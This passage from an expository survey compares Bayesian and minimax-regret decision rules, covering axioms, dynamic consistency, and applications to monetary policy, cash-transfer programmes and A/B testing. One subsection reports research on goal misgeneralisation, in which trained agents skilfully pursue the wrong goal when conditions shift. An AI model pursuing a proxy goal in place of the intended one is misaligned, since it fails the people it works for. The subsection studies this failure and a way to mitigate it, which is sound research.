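Another reply is that the list of options is often fixed. A planner who must adopt or reject one policy, for example, has no option C. But when the options are decision rules, it is less clear which ones belong on the list. In the earlier example of restricted cut-offs, the recommendation depended on which rules counted as available.

### Axioms that separate the criteria

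Chernoff also helped to start the axiomatic study of these criteria. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz took the axioms for his own criterion, a weighted average of an option's best and worst payoffs, from a discussion paper by Chernoff. Stoye (2011) characterises the Bayes, worst-case payoff, Hurwicz and worst-case regret criteria within a single framework. For three of them, the main differences are these:

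| Principle | Bayes | Worst-case payoff | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other available options do not affect the ranking | Yes | Yes | Only if they are never strictly best |
| Mixing every option with the same lottery does not affect the ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
| The planner treats no event as likelier than another | No | Yes | Yes |
| Randomising between two equally good options does no harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

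Stoye finds that the second principle, independence, is what favours worst-case regret over worst-case payoff. Suppose a court will overturn the planner's decision with probability one half and impose an option that pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. The court's decision does not depend on what the planner chooses, so it seems irrelevant to the choice between A and B. But it changes the choice of a planner who maximises the worst-case payoff. Without the court, this planner chooses B, whose lowest payoff is 4, over A, whose lowest payoff is 2. With the court, the lowest average payoff is 2 for B and 4 for A, so the planner chooses A. A planner who minimises worst-case regret chooses A either way, because the chance of being overturned halves every regret.

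The third principle, symmetry, expresses complete ignorance about the states. It applies to groups of states as well as to single ones. With three states, a prior would have to make each state as likely as the other two together, which is impossible. A planner who accepts symmetry must therefore give up either independence or the first principle, and the choice between the two worst-case criteria depends on which one they give up.

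Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the first principle as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the planner has no single set of probabilities. This makes the violations easier to understand but does not show that a planner should accept them. If the options have known payoffs that do not vary with the state, both the ambiguity and the violations disappear.

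Axioms can show what a criterion implies, but people may still disagree about which implications are worse. Replacing only the condition about never-best options with one about never-worst options gives a different criterion, which Gulko and Leung call maximin safety. Under this criterion, the planner maximises the smallest margin over the worst available option. Gulko and Leung think either condition could be more reasonable, depending on the person and the problem.

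### Objections to requiring a prior

Savage's theorem shows that anyone who follows his axioms acts as if they had a prior, but it does not determine which prior. Someone who is certain, without any evidence, that a programme does harm can satisfy all the axioms. The theorem also derives the prior from the planner's preferences, so it is little help to a planner who does not yet know what to prefer.

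Equal weights depend on how the planner describes the states, even though they may seem the natural choice for someone who knows nothing. Suppose the planner in the first example splits state 2 into two states, one with rain and one without, although rain affects no payoff. With equal weights on the three states, the average payoff is 4 for A, 4.7 for B and 6 for C. The planner now chooses C instead of A, although worst-case regret has not changed.

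Halpern and Leung object that a small change in the prior can change the decision. In their robot and cupcakes example, counting the broken cupcakes has the highest expected payoff only if the probability that one cupcake is broken is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. At 0.49 the robot should go back, and at 0.51 it should carry on. A Bayesian can answer that this sensitivity is fairly harmless, because it arises when the options are almost equally good on average. At 0.51, going back instead of carrying on lowers the expected payoff by only 200, while payoffs range from −10,000 to 10,000. However, this answer assumes that the true probability is close to one half, which the robot does not know.

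Some priors are also too complicated for anyone to state. If a planner divides people by ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,024 groups and two success rates for each. A prior has to cover all 2,048 rates and how they are related, which involves about 2.1 million pairs. Lim and Park give the example of a development economist who could not describe a prior over every possible distribution of outcomes but has a good idea of the results similar studies usually produce. Binmore (2015) writes in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* that Savage himself denied that the theory applies in "large worlds", roughly those too complicated for people to think through every possibility in advance.

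Public decisions raise the further problem of whose prior to use. Suppose two officials have normal priors for a policy's effect, both with standard deviation 0.5 but with means of −0.5 and 0.5. After a trial with a standard error of 1, the pessimist adopts the policy only if the estimate exceeds 2, while the optimist adopts it if the estimate exceeds −2. If the policy has no effect, they will disagree after 95% of trials. With a hundred times as much data, they will still disagree after 16%. Researchers can publish their results and let each reader apply a prior, but an agency has to make one decision for everyone.

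Using the wrong prior can greatly increase expected regret. If the pessimist decides and the optimist's prior is the right one, expected regret is 0.46, compared with 0.125 for "adopt if X is positive" and 0.041 for the optimist's own rule. In a simple trial, more data would remove most of this excess regret, but as earlier sections showed, it may not when the prior affects which data the planner collects or when the data cannot determine the answer.

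These objections do not show that a planner without a prior makes better decisions. A minimax-regret planner in effect relies on the least favourable prior, and this matters once the data have been observed.

### Why Bayes rules survive the data

*The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado, 2022) gives axioms under which a planner compares decision rules only by their expected payoff in each state. One axiom requires the planner to care only about how likely each action is in each state, not about which samples lead to it. This is reasonable before the data arrive, but afterwards the planner has one particular sample and may care a great deal about what to do with it.

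For a Bayesian, the two points of view agree. The expected payoff of a rule is a sum over possible samples z:

E_π[U(δ, θ)] = Σ P(z) × E_π[payoff of δ(z) | z]

The action for each sample appears only in that sample's term of the total. If another action were better after some sample, the planner could raise the total by changing the rule for that sample alone, so the original rule would not have been the best one. The best rule therefore chooses the best action after each sample, a property called dynamic consistency.

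Worst-case regret cannot be minimized separately for each sample in this way. Which state is worst depends on what the planner would do with every sample, so whether an action is right for one sample can depend on the plan for the others. It is also unclear how to apply the criterion after seeing the data. In the trial with one patient, the standard treatment cures 25% and the new treatment could cure any proportion. If the patient recovers, this rules out only a cure rate of exactly 0 for the new treatment, and if not, it rules out only a rate of exactly 1. A planner who minimizes worst-case regret over the remaining possible rates therefore gives the new treatment to 75% of people in either case, which makes the trial pointless.

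Updating every possible prior separately has the same result, because a planner who starts out certain of some state stays certain of it after almost any data. Lim and Park instead update the least favourable prior. They prove that the minimax-regret rule chooses the best action for a planner who starts with that prior and updates it on the data. The planner can then ask whether anyone could reasonably hold the updated belief.

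### A case in which the rule chooses the worse treatment

Lim and Park apply this test to an example of Stoye's, in which a fair coin assigns each of 1,100 people to one of two treatments. Treatment 0 succeeds for 550 of 1,000 people and treatment 1 for 99 of 100, so the estimated difference in success rates is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. Under the voting rule described earlier, treatment 0 gets 551 votes, 550 from its own successes and one from the single failure on treatment 1. Treatment 1 gets 549 votes, 99 from its own successes and 450 from the failures on treatment 0. The minimax-regret planner therefore chooses treatment 0.

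Every least favourable prior for 1,100 people allows only a difference of about 0.023 in either direction, and no data can change that. Under Stoye's prior, the two extra votes give treatment 0 a 52% probability of being better. The planner's choice is correct for someone with that belief, but the estimate is more than 20 standard errors from 0.023.

The example is extreme, since a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 1,000 to 100 less than once in 10^180 tries. Changing what the rule prescribes for such a sample would have practically no effect on its worst-case regret. But Lim and Park also simulate trials with 1,000 people and find that the minimax-regret rule and a 5% significance test conflict in this way with non-negligible probability, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

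A less extreme case shows why. Suppose 503 of 530 people (95%) succeed on treatment 0 and 461 of 470 (98%) succeed on treatment 1. The difference is 2.8 standard errors, but treatment 0 wins the vote by 512 to 488. Almost everyone succeeds, so the larger group collects more votes. Assigning people by a fair coin produces groups at least this uneven in about 6% of trials. Fixing equal groups in advance would have removed the conflict between the vote and the success rates.

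### Two studies of unequal relevance

Lim and Park's other example does not depend on uneven groups. A planner has estimates z₁ and z₂ of a policy's effect in two places, each with a standard error of 1, and must decide whether to adopt the policy in a third. The effect in the third place is within 2 of the effect in the first and within 1 of the effect in the second. Under the minimax-regret rule, which Kohei Yata derived, the planner adopts the policy if z₂ is at least zero and ignores z₁.

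The first study is useless against Nature's best strategy. Nature sets the effects in the second and third places to either 0.13 and 1.13 or −0.13 and −1.13. Both pairs are compatible with an effect of zero in the first place, so Nature can make the first study look the same in both cases.

Now suppose that z₁ = 5 and z₂ = −0.05. The planner rejects the policy, even though the second estimate is practically zero and the first still leaves a positive effect of 1.04 after we subtract the usual margin of 1.96 and the largest possible difference of 2. Under every least favourable prior, the effect in the first place is at most 3.13, and at most 0.87 if rejection is the right decision. Rejecting the policy therefore means assuming that chance raised the first estimate by more than four standard errors.

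This seems a stronger criticism than the 1,100-person example, because the problem is not confined to samples that almost never occur. But it depends on the planner really believing the limit of 2. Someone who suspects that the first place could differ by much more has a better reason to ignore that place.

### An experiment in Saudi Arabia

Lim and Park look for similar conflicts in an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott. Most of the 500 participants, all Saudi men, privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half the true figure. Each man could then sign his wife up for a job-matching service or take a cash bonus instead. The information raised the share who signed up from 23.5% to 32%.

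Lim and Park divide the men by up to three of twelve characteristics at a time, which gives 18,291 overlapping groups with at least five men in each arm. They then compare three rules for deciding whether to give the information to a group: the minimax-regret rule, a one-sided significance test, and the empirical success rule.

| Disagreement | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| 5% test favours informing, minimax regret does not | 3 |
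| Minimax regret favours informing, 5% test does not | 10,304 |
| Empirical success favours informing, minimax regret does not | 994 |
| Minimax regret favours informing, empirical success does not | 552 |

With a 10% test, the first figure rises to 21 and the second falls to 8,434. So the minimax-regret planner very rarely withholds information that a significance test supports, and usually acts on weaker evidence than the test requires.

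The leading example of such a conflict is also weaker than it looks. The men in it had unemployed wives, knew few other participants and gave low estimates of other men's support. Seven of the 30 informed men signed up, as did 1 of the 16 others. The vote goes against information by 24 to 22, mainly because 23 informed men did not sign up. Lim and Park's test gives a p-value of 0.041, but it relies on a normal approximation that is poor with a single sign-up in one arm. Fisher's exact test gives about 0.15. With so many overlapping groups, we should also expect a few low p-values by chance.

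Disagreements with the empirical success rule are more common, at about 8% of groups, and some are harder to defend. In the 552 groups in the last row, the minimax-regret planner gives men the information even though a smaller share of informed men signed up. This can happen when the uninformed group is larger. If 1 of 10 informed men and 4 of 20 uninformed men sign up, information wins the vote by 17 to 13.

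### Criteria that are consistent by construction

Lim and Park propose judging a rule by the average, over possible samples, of its worst expected regret after each sample. Let μ be the planner's probability distribution over samples, and let Q(z) be the set of beliefs about the state that the planner would consider after seeing z. The planner minimises

E_μ[max over π in Q(z) of E_π[regret of δ(z)]]

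They also give a version for payoffs. As with a Bayes rule, each sample has its own term, so the planner has no reason to change the plan later. If every rule is available, μ does not affect what the planner does with any sample, so it only needs to exist. The development economist who knows what results to expect could supply it. The Bayes criterion is the special case in which μ comes from a prior and Q(z) contains only the updated prior.

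For the payoff version, Lim and Park derive the criterion from three axioms:

- For bets that depend only on the data, the planner maximises expected payoff.
- In comparing two rules that differ only after sample z, the planner ignores what the rules prescribe after other samples.
- After any one sample, the planner judges actions by their lowest expected payoff over a set of beliefs.

The argument for regret starts from Stoye's axioms and adds two more. One extends the principle about extra options to all bets that depend only on the data, and the other corresponds to the second axiom in the argument for payoffs. Extra options can still change the planner's choice when the payoffs depend on the state.

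In their applications, Q(z) contains the states in a confidence interval, and the planner acts as if the truth must lie there, which Manski calls as-if optimisation. Suppose the interval for a treatment effect is the estimate plus or minus some margin. The largest possible loss from adopting the treatment is then smaller than that from rejecting it exactly when the estimate is positive, so the planner follows the empirical success rule whatever the confidence level. In the 1,100-person example, the planner chooses treatment 1. The planner also follows a difference based on three patients as readily as one based on three hundred, which earlier sections showed can work badly.

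In the two-study example, the as-if planner combines both intervals and adopts the policy if the middle of the overlap is positive. Lim and Park map the decisions for all pairs of estimates. If the two estimates differ by no more than 1, the as-if planner follows the second study, as the minimax-regret planner does. If z₂ is −0.05, the as-if planner adopts the policy when z₁, the first study's estimate, is above 1.05. It also rejects the policy when z₂ is slightly positive and z₁ is strongly negative, whereas the minimax-regret planner would adopt it.

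This flexibility raises the worst-case regret of the as-if rule in this example to about 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the minimax-regret rule, because the worst case can now be one in which the first study misleads the planner. Lim and Park also allow Q(z) to be any set, including one that never changes with the data. Dynamic consistency therefore rules out plans that the planner will want to abandon, but it does not determine which beliefs the planner should use after seeing the data.

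### Several priors, before and after the data

A planner with a set of priors can face the same conflict. In the example from the previous section, the effect in the trial region is either $25 or −$25 with equal probability, and the effect in the other region can differ from it by up to $50. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compare taking the worst prior before the data with taking it afterwards. In the game against Nature, Nature chooses a prior before seeing the sample in the first case and after seeing it in the second.

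With a trial of 100 households and a standard error of $100, the best plan before seeing the data is to treat everyone if the estimate is positive and nobody otherwise. After seeing the data, the best action is to treat 75% of households if the estimate is positive and 25% if it is negative. The table gives the highest expected regret per household over the set of priors.

| Rule | Judged before the data | Judged after an estimate of $50 |
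|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone or nobody | $30.10 | $46.90 |
| Treat 75% or 25% | $33.80 | $35.20 |

If the planner can treat a fraction of the population, the two approaches agree only if the difference between the regions is too small to reverse the sign of the effect. If the planner must treat everyone or nobody, they agree for trials of up to about 730 households, the limit given earlier. In larger trials, the best action after seeing the data is still to follow the sign of the estimate, but the best cut-off to choose before seeing the data is no longer zero. With 10,000 households, cut-offs of about $18 and −$18 are tied for best.

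Deciding after the data does not always give more sensible advice. In this example, the planner treats only 75% of households even if the estimate is $1,000, because the prior allows only two effects in the trial region. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also find cases where another rule has lower worst-case regret whatever the effect in the trial region. They do not recommend one approach over the other.

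### When committing in advance is the point

A defender of worst-case regret can accept all these conflicts and reply that a decision rule is meant to be binding. Lim and Park's own examples include a regulator who publishes a drug approval rule and then rejects a drug that satisfies it, and a researcher who specifies an analysis in advance and then changes it because the result is too noisy. Many people would want to prevent both. If a planner makes exceptions after seeing the data, the regret calculated for the rule is no longer the regret of what the planner actually does.

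The table above shows what commitment is worth to a planner with several priors. Before the trial, the planner would pay up to $3.70 per household to be held to the plan of treating everyone or nobody. After an estimate of $50, the planner would pay up to $11.70 per household to be released from it. Each figure is correct by the standard used to calculate it, and the principle of dynamic consistency does not determine which standard the planner should use.

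Committing to a rule in advance can even help a Bayesian if other people respond to the rule. Suppose a regulator approves every drug that seems more likely than not to be beneficial. Firms then have a reason to test poor candidates in the hope of a lucky result. A stricter published standard discourages them, although the regulator will sometimes have to reject a drug that it would otherwise prefer to approve. The formula that splits a Bayesian's expected payoff by sample assumes that the rule does not affect which drugs firms test.

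This defence works best when the rule covers many decisions or when the people applying it have an interest in the outcome. It is weaker for a planner who makes one decision in good faith. That planner gains nothing by choosing a treatment that succeeded for 55% of people over one that succeeded for 99%, and an average over samples that did not occur is a poor reason to do so. The planner could instead commit to groups of equal size, which would prevent the conflict, so no one would have to follow a recommendation they no longer believe.

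## Simulations, real data and training experiments

How much the choice of criterion matters in a real problem depends on how noisy the data are and how closely the prior matches the truth, so researchers can't work it out from principle. They can measure it by simulating decisions and recording the regret, but they have to choose the states in which to test the rules, and this choice can determine the result in advance.

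### Interest rates for 2006 and 2007

In Kitagawa and Martinalli's application, the planner is the US Federal Reserve at the start of 2006. It chooses a path for its main interest rate over eight quarters, aiming for 2% inflation and output at its trend. The loss is the discounted sum of squared deviations from these two targets. The state consists of the coefficients of a structural vector autoregression, a model in which each variable depends on the last four quarters of all the variables and on current shocks, such as an unexpected rate change. Kitagawa and Martinalli estimate the model from 144 quarters of data.

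There are two regimes. In the surprise regime, the Fed sets a new rate each quarter while the public keeps expecting its usual behaviour. In the announcement regime, the Fed announces in advance the rates it expects to set in the first, fourth and eighth quarters. In both, a plug-in planner chooses the path of rates that would be best if the estimated coefficients were exact. A Bayesian planner chooses the path with the lowest average loss under the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data.

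An example with a single interest rate shows why the plug-in and Bayesian planners choose differently. Suppose inflation is one point above target, and raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by b points. The estimate of b, written b̂, has a standard error of 0.2. The plug-in planner raises the rate by 1/b̂ points. With a flat prior, the Bayesian planner raises it by b̂/(b̂² + 0.2²) points.

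| Estimate of b | Rate rise, plug-in rule | Rate rise, Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.2 | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 20 points | 1.2 points |

The Bayesian planner never raises the rate by more than 2.5 points. The plug-in planner makes very large changes whenever the estimate is close to zero. If the estimate is normally distributed, these changes make the plug-in rule's expected regret infinite for every nonzero b. The plug-in rule therefore does badly on both criteria in this example, so beating it is not evidence for one criterion over the other.

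The full model gives similar behaviour. The actual rate was 3.98% at the end of 2005. In the surprise regime, the plug-in path reaches 15.2% in the second quarter, falls for three quarters and climbs to 16.2% in the seventh. The Bayes path is smoother and more moderate. Under the planner's posterior, the expected loss is 55.3 for the Bayes path, 66.2 for the plug-in path and 67.9 for the Fed's actual path. In the announcement regime, these losses are 68.6, 179.5 and 150.2. The Bayes path minimises this measure by construction, so these figures do not test the prior. The choice of rule matters less if the planner also dislikes large rate changes. When the penalty on such changes is strong enough to make the Bayes path as smooth as the actual one, the Bayes and plug-in paths nearly coincide.

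Kitagawa and Martinalli also drop the outside information that identifies the Fed's surprises, so that many versions of the model fit the data equally well. The planner averages over what the data can reveal and takes the worst case over the rest. Average worst-case regret is 26.5 for the rule designed to minimise it and 49.5 for the plug-in version. The corresponding rules have almost the same worst-case loss, 101.0 and 103.8. For 98% of posterior draws, the worst case for loss is the most extreme version of the model that the restrictions allow, in which inflation and output vary widely whatever path the planner chooses. Regret subtracts the oracle's loss, which removes the loss from this unavoidable variation, so it separates the rules better.

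### Testing a Bayes rule on its own posterior

Kitagawa and Martinalli compare the rules across states by drawing 5,000 sets of coefficients from the posterior and treating each in turn as the truth. For each set, they simulate 400 estimates, apply the rules and average the losses. They also include a James–Stein rule, which pulls the plug-in path towards a constant rate.

| | Surprise regime | Announcement regime |
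|---|---|---|
| States in which the Bayes rule beats the plug-in rule | over 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Plug-in regret divided by Bayes regret, median | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| States in which the James–Stein rule beats the plug-in rule | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| Plug-in regret divided by James–Stein regret, median | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The design favours prior expected regret, because the test states come from nearly the same beliefs that the Bayes rule uses. For example, the pessimistic planner from earlier sections has a prior with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and adopts if X exceeds 2. If the true effect is 1 and the trial gives exactly that estimate, the planner's posterior has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.45. The table compares the rules in simulated trials where the true effect is drawn from this posterior, drawn from the posterior under a flat prior, or fixed at 1.

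| States used in the test | Average regret, adopt if X > 2 | Average regret, adopt if X > 0 | States in which "adopt if X > 2" is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's posterior | 0.09 | 0.11 | 67% |
| Flat-prior posterior | 0.62 | 0.10 | 16% |
| True effect of 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0% |

The pessimist's own simulation supports the pessimist's rule, even though that rule's regret is more than five times as high in the true state. A simulation on posterior draws shows how much a planner can expect to gain if the prior is about right, but it cannot show that the prior is right.

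Kitagawa and Martinalli limit this problem in two ways. They choose the strength of the prior by how well it predicts the data, and they measure sampling noise with a nearly flat prior so that the prior does not count twice. The test would have been harder if they had also drawn the test states from the estimation with the nearly flat prior.

Their results also depend on which states they leave out. In the announcement regime, they discard the 2,476 of 10,000 posterior draws in which some combination of announcements hardly moves interest rates. Among the states they keep, the median regret ratio is 5.9 in the quarter closest to this cut-off and 1.5 in the quarter farthest from it, where the plug-in rule wins 15.5% of the time. Raising the cut-off fivefold would lower the overall ratio from 3.0 to about 1.4.

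In the surprise regime, they drop the 1.1% of simulated estimates that lead to very extreme paths under either rule. The plug-in rule has the larger loss in 99.8% of these. Keeping the other 0.2%, roughly 40 of the two million estimates, would have reversed the ranking in 31 of the 5,000 states. In the states they keep, they allow ideal paths as large as an interest rate of about 106% for two years, far outside anything in the data behind the model.

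The worst-case criterion can rate two rules equally even when one is better in every state, as the James–Stein comparison shows. In large samples, the plug-in path behaves like the ideal path plus normal noise. Suppose the path consists of seven rates with independent errors of variance 1 and equal weights. The plug-in rule then has a regret of 7 in every state. The James–Stein rule has a regret of 2 if the ideal path is the constant rate it pulls towards, and its regret rises towards 7 as the ideal path moves away from that rate. It is better in every state, and so under every prior. But if the ideal path can be arbitrarily far away, both rules have a worst-case regret of 7.

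### The price of waiting for more evidence

In the problem described earlier, where a planner can pay for a follow-up study before deciding, Epanomeritakis and Viviano count the cost of the study as part of regret. The minimax-regret planner runs the study only if |X|/s is below a threshold, which falls as the study becomes more expensive. The A-value, short for abstention value, is the cost at which the threshold equals |X|/s, so the planner is indifferent between deciding now and running the study. Readers can compare the A-value with their own estimate of the study's cost.

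The table applies their thresholds to the cash-transfer example, where s is $100 per household and the follow-up is as precise as the first trial.

| Estimated gain per household | Two-sided p-value | A-value per household | A-value for 10,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.99 | $20 | $200,000 |
| $26.50 | 0.79 | $10 | $100,000 |
| $56.40 | 0.57 | $5 | $50,000 |
| $88 | 0.38 | $2.50 | $25,000 |
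| $196 | 0.05 | $0.15 | $1,500 |

A planner who asks for more evidence whenever the p-value exceeds 0.05 therefore acts as if a second, equally precise study cost only 0.15% of a standard error per household. If the second study could reveal the effect exactly, the implied cost would be about 7%.

For a given p-value, the A-value is proportional to the standard error, because a noisier estimate leaves room for larger mistakes. It therefore ranks studies differently from the p-value. Epanomeritakis and Viviano compare a programme in Bangladesh (p-value 0.28, standard error 10.6) with one in Kenya (p-value 0.38, standard error 1.0). Judged by p-values, the Kenyan evidence is less conclusive, but a follow-up in Bangladesh is worth over six times as much.

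### Forty-two cash-transfer programmes

These two programmes come from a reanalysis of 42 evaluations of unconditional cash transfers, using data that Tommaso Crosta and colleagues had collected. The effects are in dollars of monthly household consumption per $100 transferred. To turn A-values into research budgets, Epanomeritakis and Viviano imagine a $10 million rollout that gives $1,000 to each of 10,000 households and affects consumption for a year. They assume that each follow-up would be as precise as the original study.

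The median break-even cost is $3,468, and the mean is $309,487. Programmes in Nepal, Kenya and Ghana, with break-even costs of $6.8 million, $3.4 million and $1.4 million, account for about 90% of the total. They are the only three for which a $500,000 follow-up would be worthwhile. Deducting administrative costs of 24% of the transfer raises the median to $15,669, but the number of programmes that merit a $500,000 follow-up is still three.

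The figure for Nepal depends on effects that are hard to believe. The estimate is −$3.9 a month per $100 transferred, with a standard error of $37.3. If the planner decided on this estimate alone, the worst states would be effects of about $28 a month in either direction. Over a year, a $100 transfer would raise or lower a household's consumption by about $336. For a study this noisy, the method's weak assumption about which effects are possible becomes a strong one. Opocher notes that critics of the minimax approach often object to implausible worst cases. The objection has less force for Ghana, where the same calculation gives about $73 a year.

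Treating studies separately can also make evidence look weaker than it is. Epanomeritakis and Viviano apply the A-value to a trial of aspirin after a stroke, dividing 19,285 patients into eight groups by age and sex. None of the eight estimated effects on survival is statistically significant. They assume that each decision affects 100,000 future patients, value a life at $14.2 million and put the cost of a 1,000-patient trial at $42 million. A new trial is then worthwhile for five groups, including men aged 61 to 70, and the planner should recommend aspirin immediately for the other three, including men aged 71 to 80. A planner who thought aspirin probably works similarly in men of neighbouring ages could use the results for one group to inform the decision for the other.

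### Why empirical Bayes ranks the programmes differently

Empirical Bayes uses data from all the studies to assess each one. Epanomeritakis and Viviano fit a normal prior to the 42 programmes, with a mean of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 2.09. They then rank the programmes by how much a follow-up would raise expected welfare under that prior. If an agency could fund ten follow-ups, the empirical Bayes and A-value rankings would have only five programmes in common, or three after accounting for administrative costs.

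Nepal ranks first by A-value and close to last by empirical Bayes. Its estimate is so noisy that empirical Bayes puts 99.7% of the weight on the prior, which gives an expected effect of $2.96 a month. An equally noisy follow-up study would have to show a loss of about $950 a month per $100 transferred to push that expected effect below zero. An agency that trusts the prior would therefore not pay for the follow-up, while one that does not would see the decision as based on almost no evidence.

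The two methods give closer values when the estimate is informative. For a Ugandan programme with an estimate of −$2.6 and a standard error of $2.9, the A-value is $83,892 and the empirical Bayes value is about $50,000 at the same conversion rate.

The fitted prior also affects immediate decisions. Before administrative costs, all 42 programmes have a positive expected effect, including the four with negative estimates. This is reasonable if the 42 effects come from one distribution, but the programmes differ in country, size and design. The worst states for Nepal are more than 12 standard deviations from the mean of the fitted prior, so the prior gives almost no weight to the states that determine worst-case regret.

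To compare the rankings, Epanomeritakis and Viviano simulate new data 500 times, with each programme's true effect set to its original estimate. They measure the welfare from funding between 5 and 20 follow-ups. With administrative costs, funding the programmes with the highest A-values gives the most welfare at every budget. Without those costs, ranking by A-value is best for budgets below 13 studies and does about as well as ranking by p-value above that. The gains from empirical Bayes level off as the budget grows.

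Treating the estimates as the true effects favours the A-value, because estimates vary more than true effects do. It puts Nepal's effect 3.3 standard deviations below the mean of the fitted prior, and an effect of $11.5, the size of the Bangladeshi programme's, is 4.1 standard deviations above it. Empirical Bayes discounts such estimates as mostly noise, which is a mistake here only because the simulation defines them as the truth. If the true effects had come from the fitted prior, empirical Bayes would have had the advantage.

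### Fat tails in online experiments

Large websites run thousands of A/B tests, in which some users see a new version and others the old one, so they can estimate a prior from many past effects. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2020) ask how a company should divide a limited number of users among many ideas. The best split depends on how common very large effects are.

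Suppose the average idea does slight harm, so the company uses an idea only after an encouraging test. Under a normal prior, small tests are nearly worthless because their results are too noisy to outweigh the prior. For the pessimistic planner, a trial with a standard error of 1 is worth 0.0010, and one with four times as many people is worth 0.0126, about three times as much as four small trials of different ideas combined.

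Now suppose that the prior has a fat tail, with the probability of an effect larger than t falling in proportion to t^(−α). In a small test of n users, only ideas with effects well above the standard error, σ/√n, stand out. The average gain from such ideas is proportional to

∫ t × t^(−α−1) dt = (σ/√n)^(1−α) / (α − 1)

with the integral running from σ/√n upwards. The value of a small test is then roughly proportional to n^((α−1)/2). If α is above 3, doubling the users more than doubles the value, so a few large tests are best. If α is between 1 and 3, doubling the users less than doubles the value, and the company should test more ideas on fewer users each. With α = 2, four small tests are worth twice as much as one large one.

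Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail of the distribution of effects from past experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found it extremely fat. They concluded that Bing should try more ideas, even with smaller tests. A company that fitted a normal prior to the same effects would draw the opposite conclusion if most of its ideas were slightly harmful.

A planner who minimises worst-case regret would spread users evenly over the ideas, however fat the tail of the distribution of effects. Each additional user reduces an idea's worst-case regret by less than the one before, and an untested idea has the highest worst-case regret. The two criteria therefore lead to more similar experimental designs when tails are fat. The estimate of the tail is uncertain, though, because it depends on the few experiments with the largest effects.

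### Training agents for low regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Developers often train it on many versions of a game, called levels, and then use it on levels that may differ from the training levels. In the terms used so far, the level is the state and the distribution of training levels acts as the prior.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal but pursues it skilfully. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to that corner does well in training without having learned to look for cheese. If the cheese is moved, the mouse still finds its way through the maze skilfully, but it goes to the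 corner.

Suppose finding the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one of every 1,000 training levels. Always going to the corner then lowers average reward by at most 0.001, so training that stops slightly short of the best average may well produce an agent that does this. Its worst-case regret is 1 no matter how rare those levels are.

The criteria conflict only because training is imperfect. The agent can see the maze, so one way of behaving is best in every level and has zero regret by both measures. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.001 of the minimum loses at most 0.001 in any level, and therefore on average under any new distribution of levels. An agent whose average reward is within 0.001 of the maximum can lose everything once the rare levels become common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

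They then train agents in randomly generated grid worlds, in two ways:

- Domain randomisation draws levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent for the highest average reward.
- Regret-based environment design adds a second program that keeps changing the training levels, looking for those in which the agent has high regret.

Agents trained by domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal on test levels in which the two goals conflict much more often than in training. Regret-based training was more robust, but it did not always find a minimax-regret agent, and some agents still learned the wrong goal. The more advanced regret-based methods failed less often.

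Such failures do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the second program finds the levels with the highest regret. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the program falls short of this. Finding those levels is hard because regret depends on the best possible reward in each level, which the developers usually have to approximate.

Training for the highest worst-case reward would not be a good substitute. If the cheese is unreachable in one maze, every agent earns zero there, so the worst-case reward is the same for all of them. Regret in that maze is also zero for every agent, so a search for high regret selects levels in which the agent could do better.

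The experiment favours worst-case regret because the test levels were rare in training. It also assumes that developers can generate such levels and that the reward is correct in them. If developers had written the reward with only the usual mazes in mind, it might be wrong in unusual ones, and training on those would teach the agent the wrong behaviour more thoroughly.

### How far the test conditions moved from the prior

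The pessimistic planner's example gives a sense of how much error in the prior it takes to change the ranking. Keep the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.5, as the planner believes, but let their mean differ from the planner's −0.5. "Adopt if X exceeds 2" has lower average regret than "adopt if X is positive" until the mean rises to about −0.18. An error of roughly two-thirds of the prior's standard deviation is therefore enough to reverse the result. In the three comparisons, the test states were at very different distances from the prior:

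| Study | Source of the prior | States used in the test | Better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa and Martinalli | Standard assumptions about economic data, tuned to 144 quarters | Posterior draws under almost the same prior | Bayes rule, against a plug-in rule |
| Epanomeritakis and Viviano | Normal distribution fitted to 42 estimates | The raw estimates, some over 3 standard deviations from the prior mean | A-value ranking, against empirical Bayes |
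| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Distribution of training levels | Levels that were rare in training | Regret-based training, against training for average reward |

The method based on a prior won when the test states came from that prior's posterior, and lost when they came from far outside it. The theory predicts this pattern, so it is weak evidence of how good priors are in practice. The interest-rate study also did not test a minimax-regret rule, so it cannot rank the two criteria even in the setting it studied.

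A more informative test would use states chosen independently of both methods. For example, researchers could fit a prior to the earlier programmes in the cash-transfer data, use each method to decide from small pilots which later programmes to adopt or study further, and score those decisions against large trials of the same programmes. The large trials would have to be precise enough for their estimates to be treated as the true effects. The Nepalese study, with its standard error of $37, is not.
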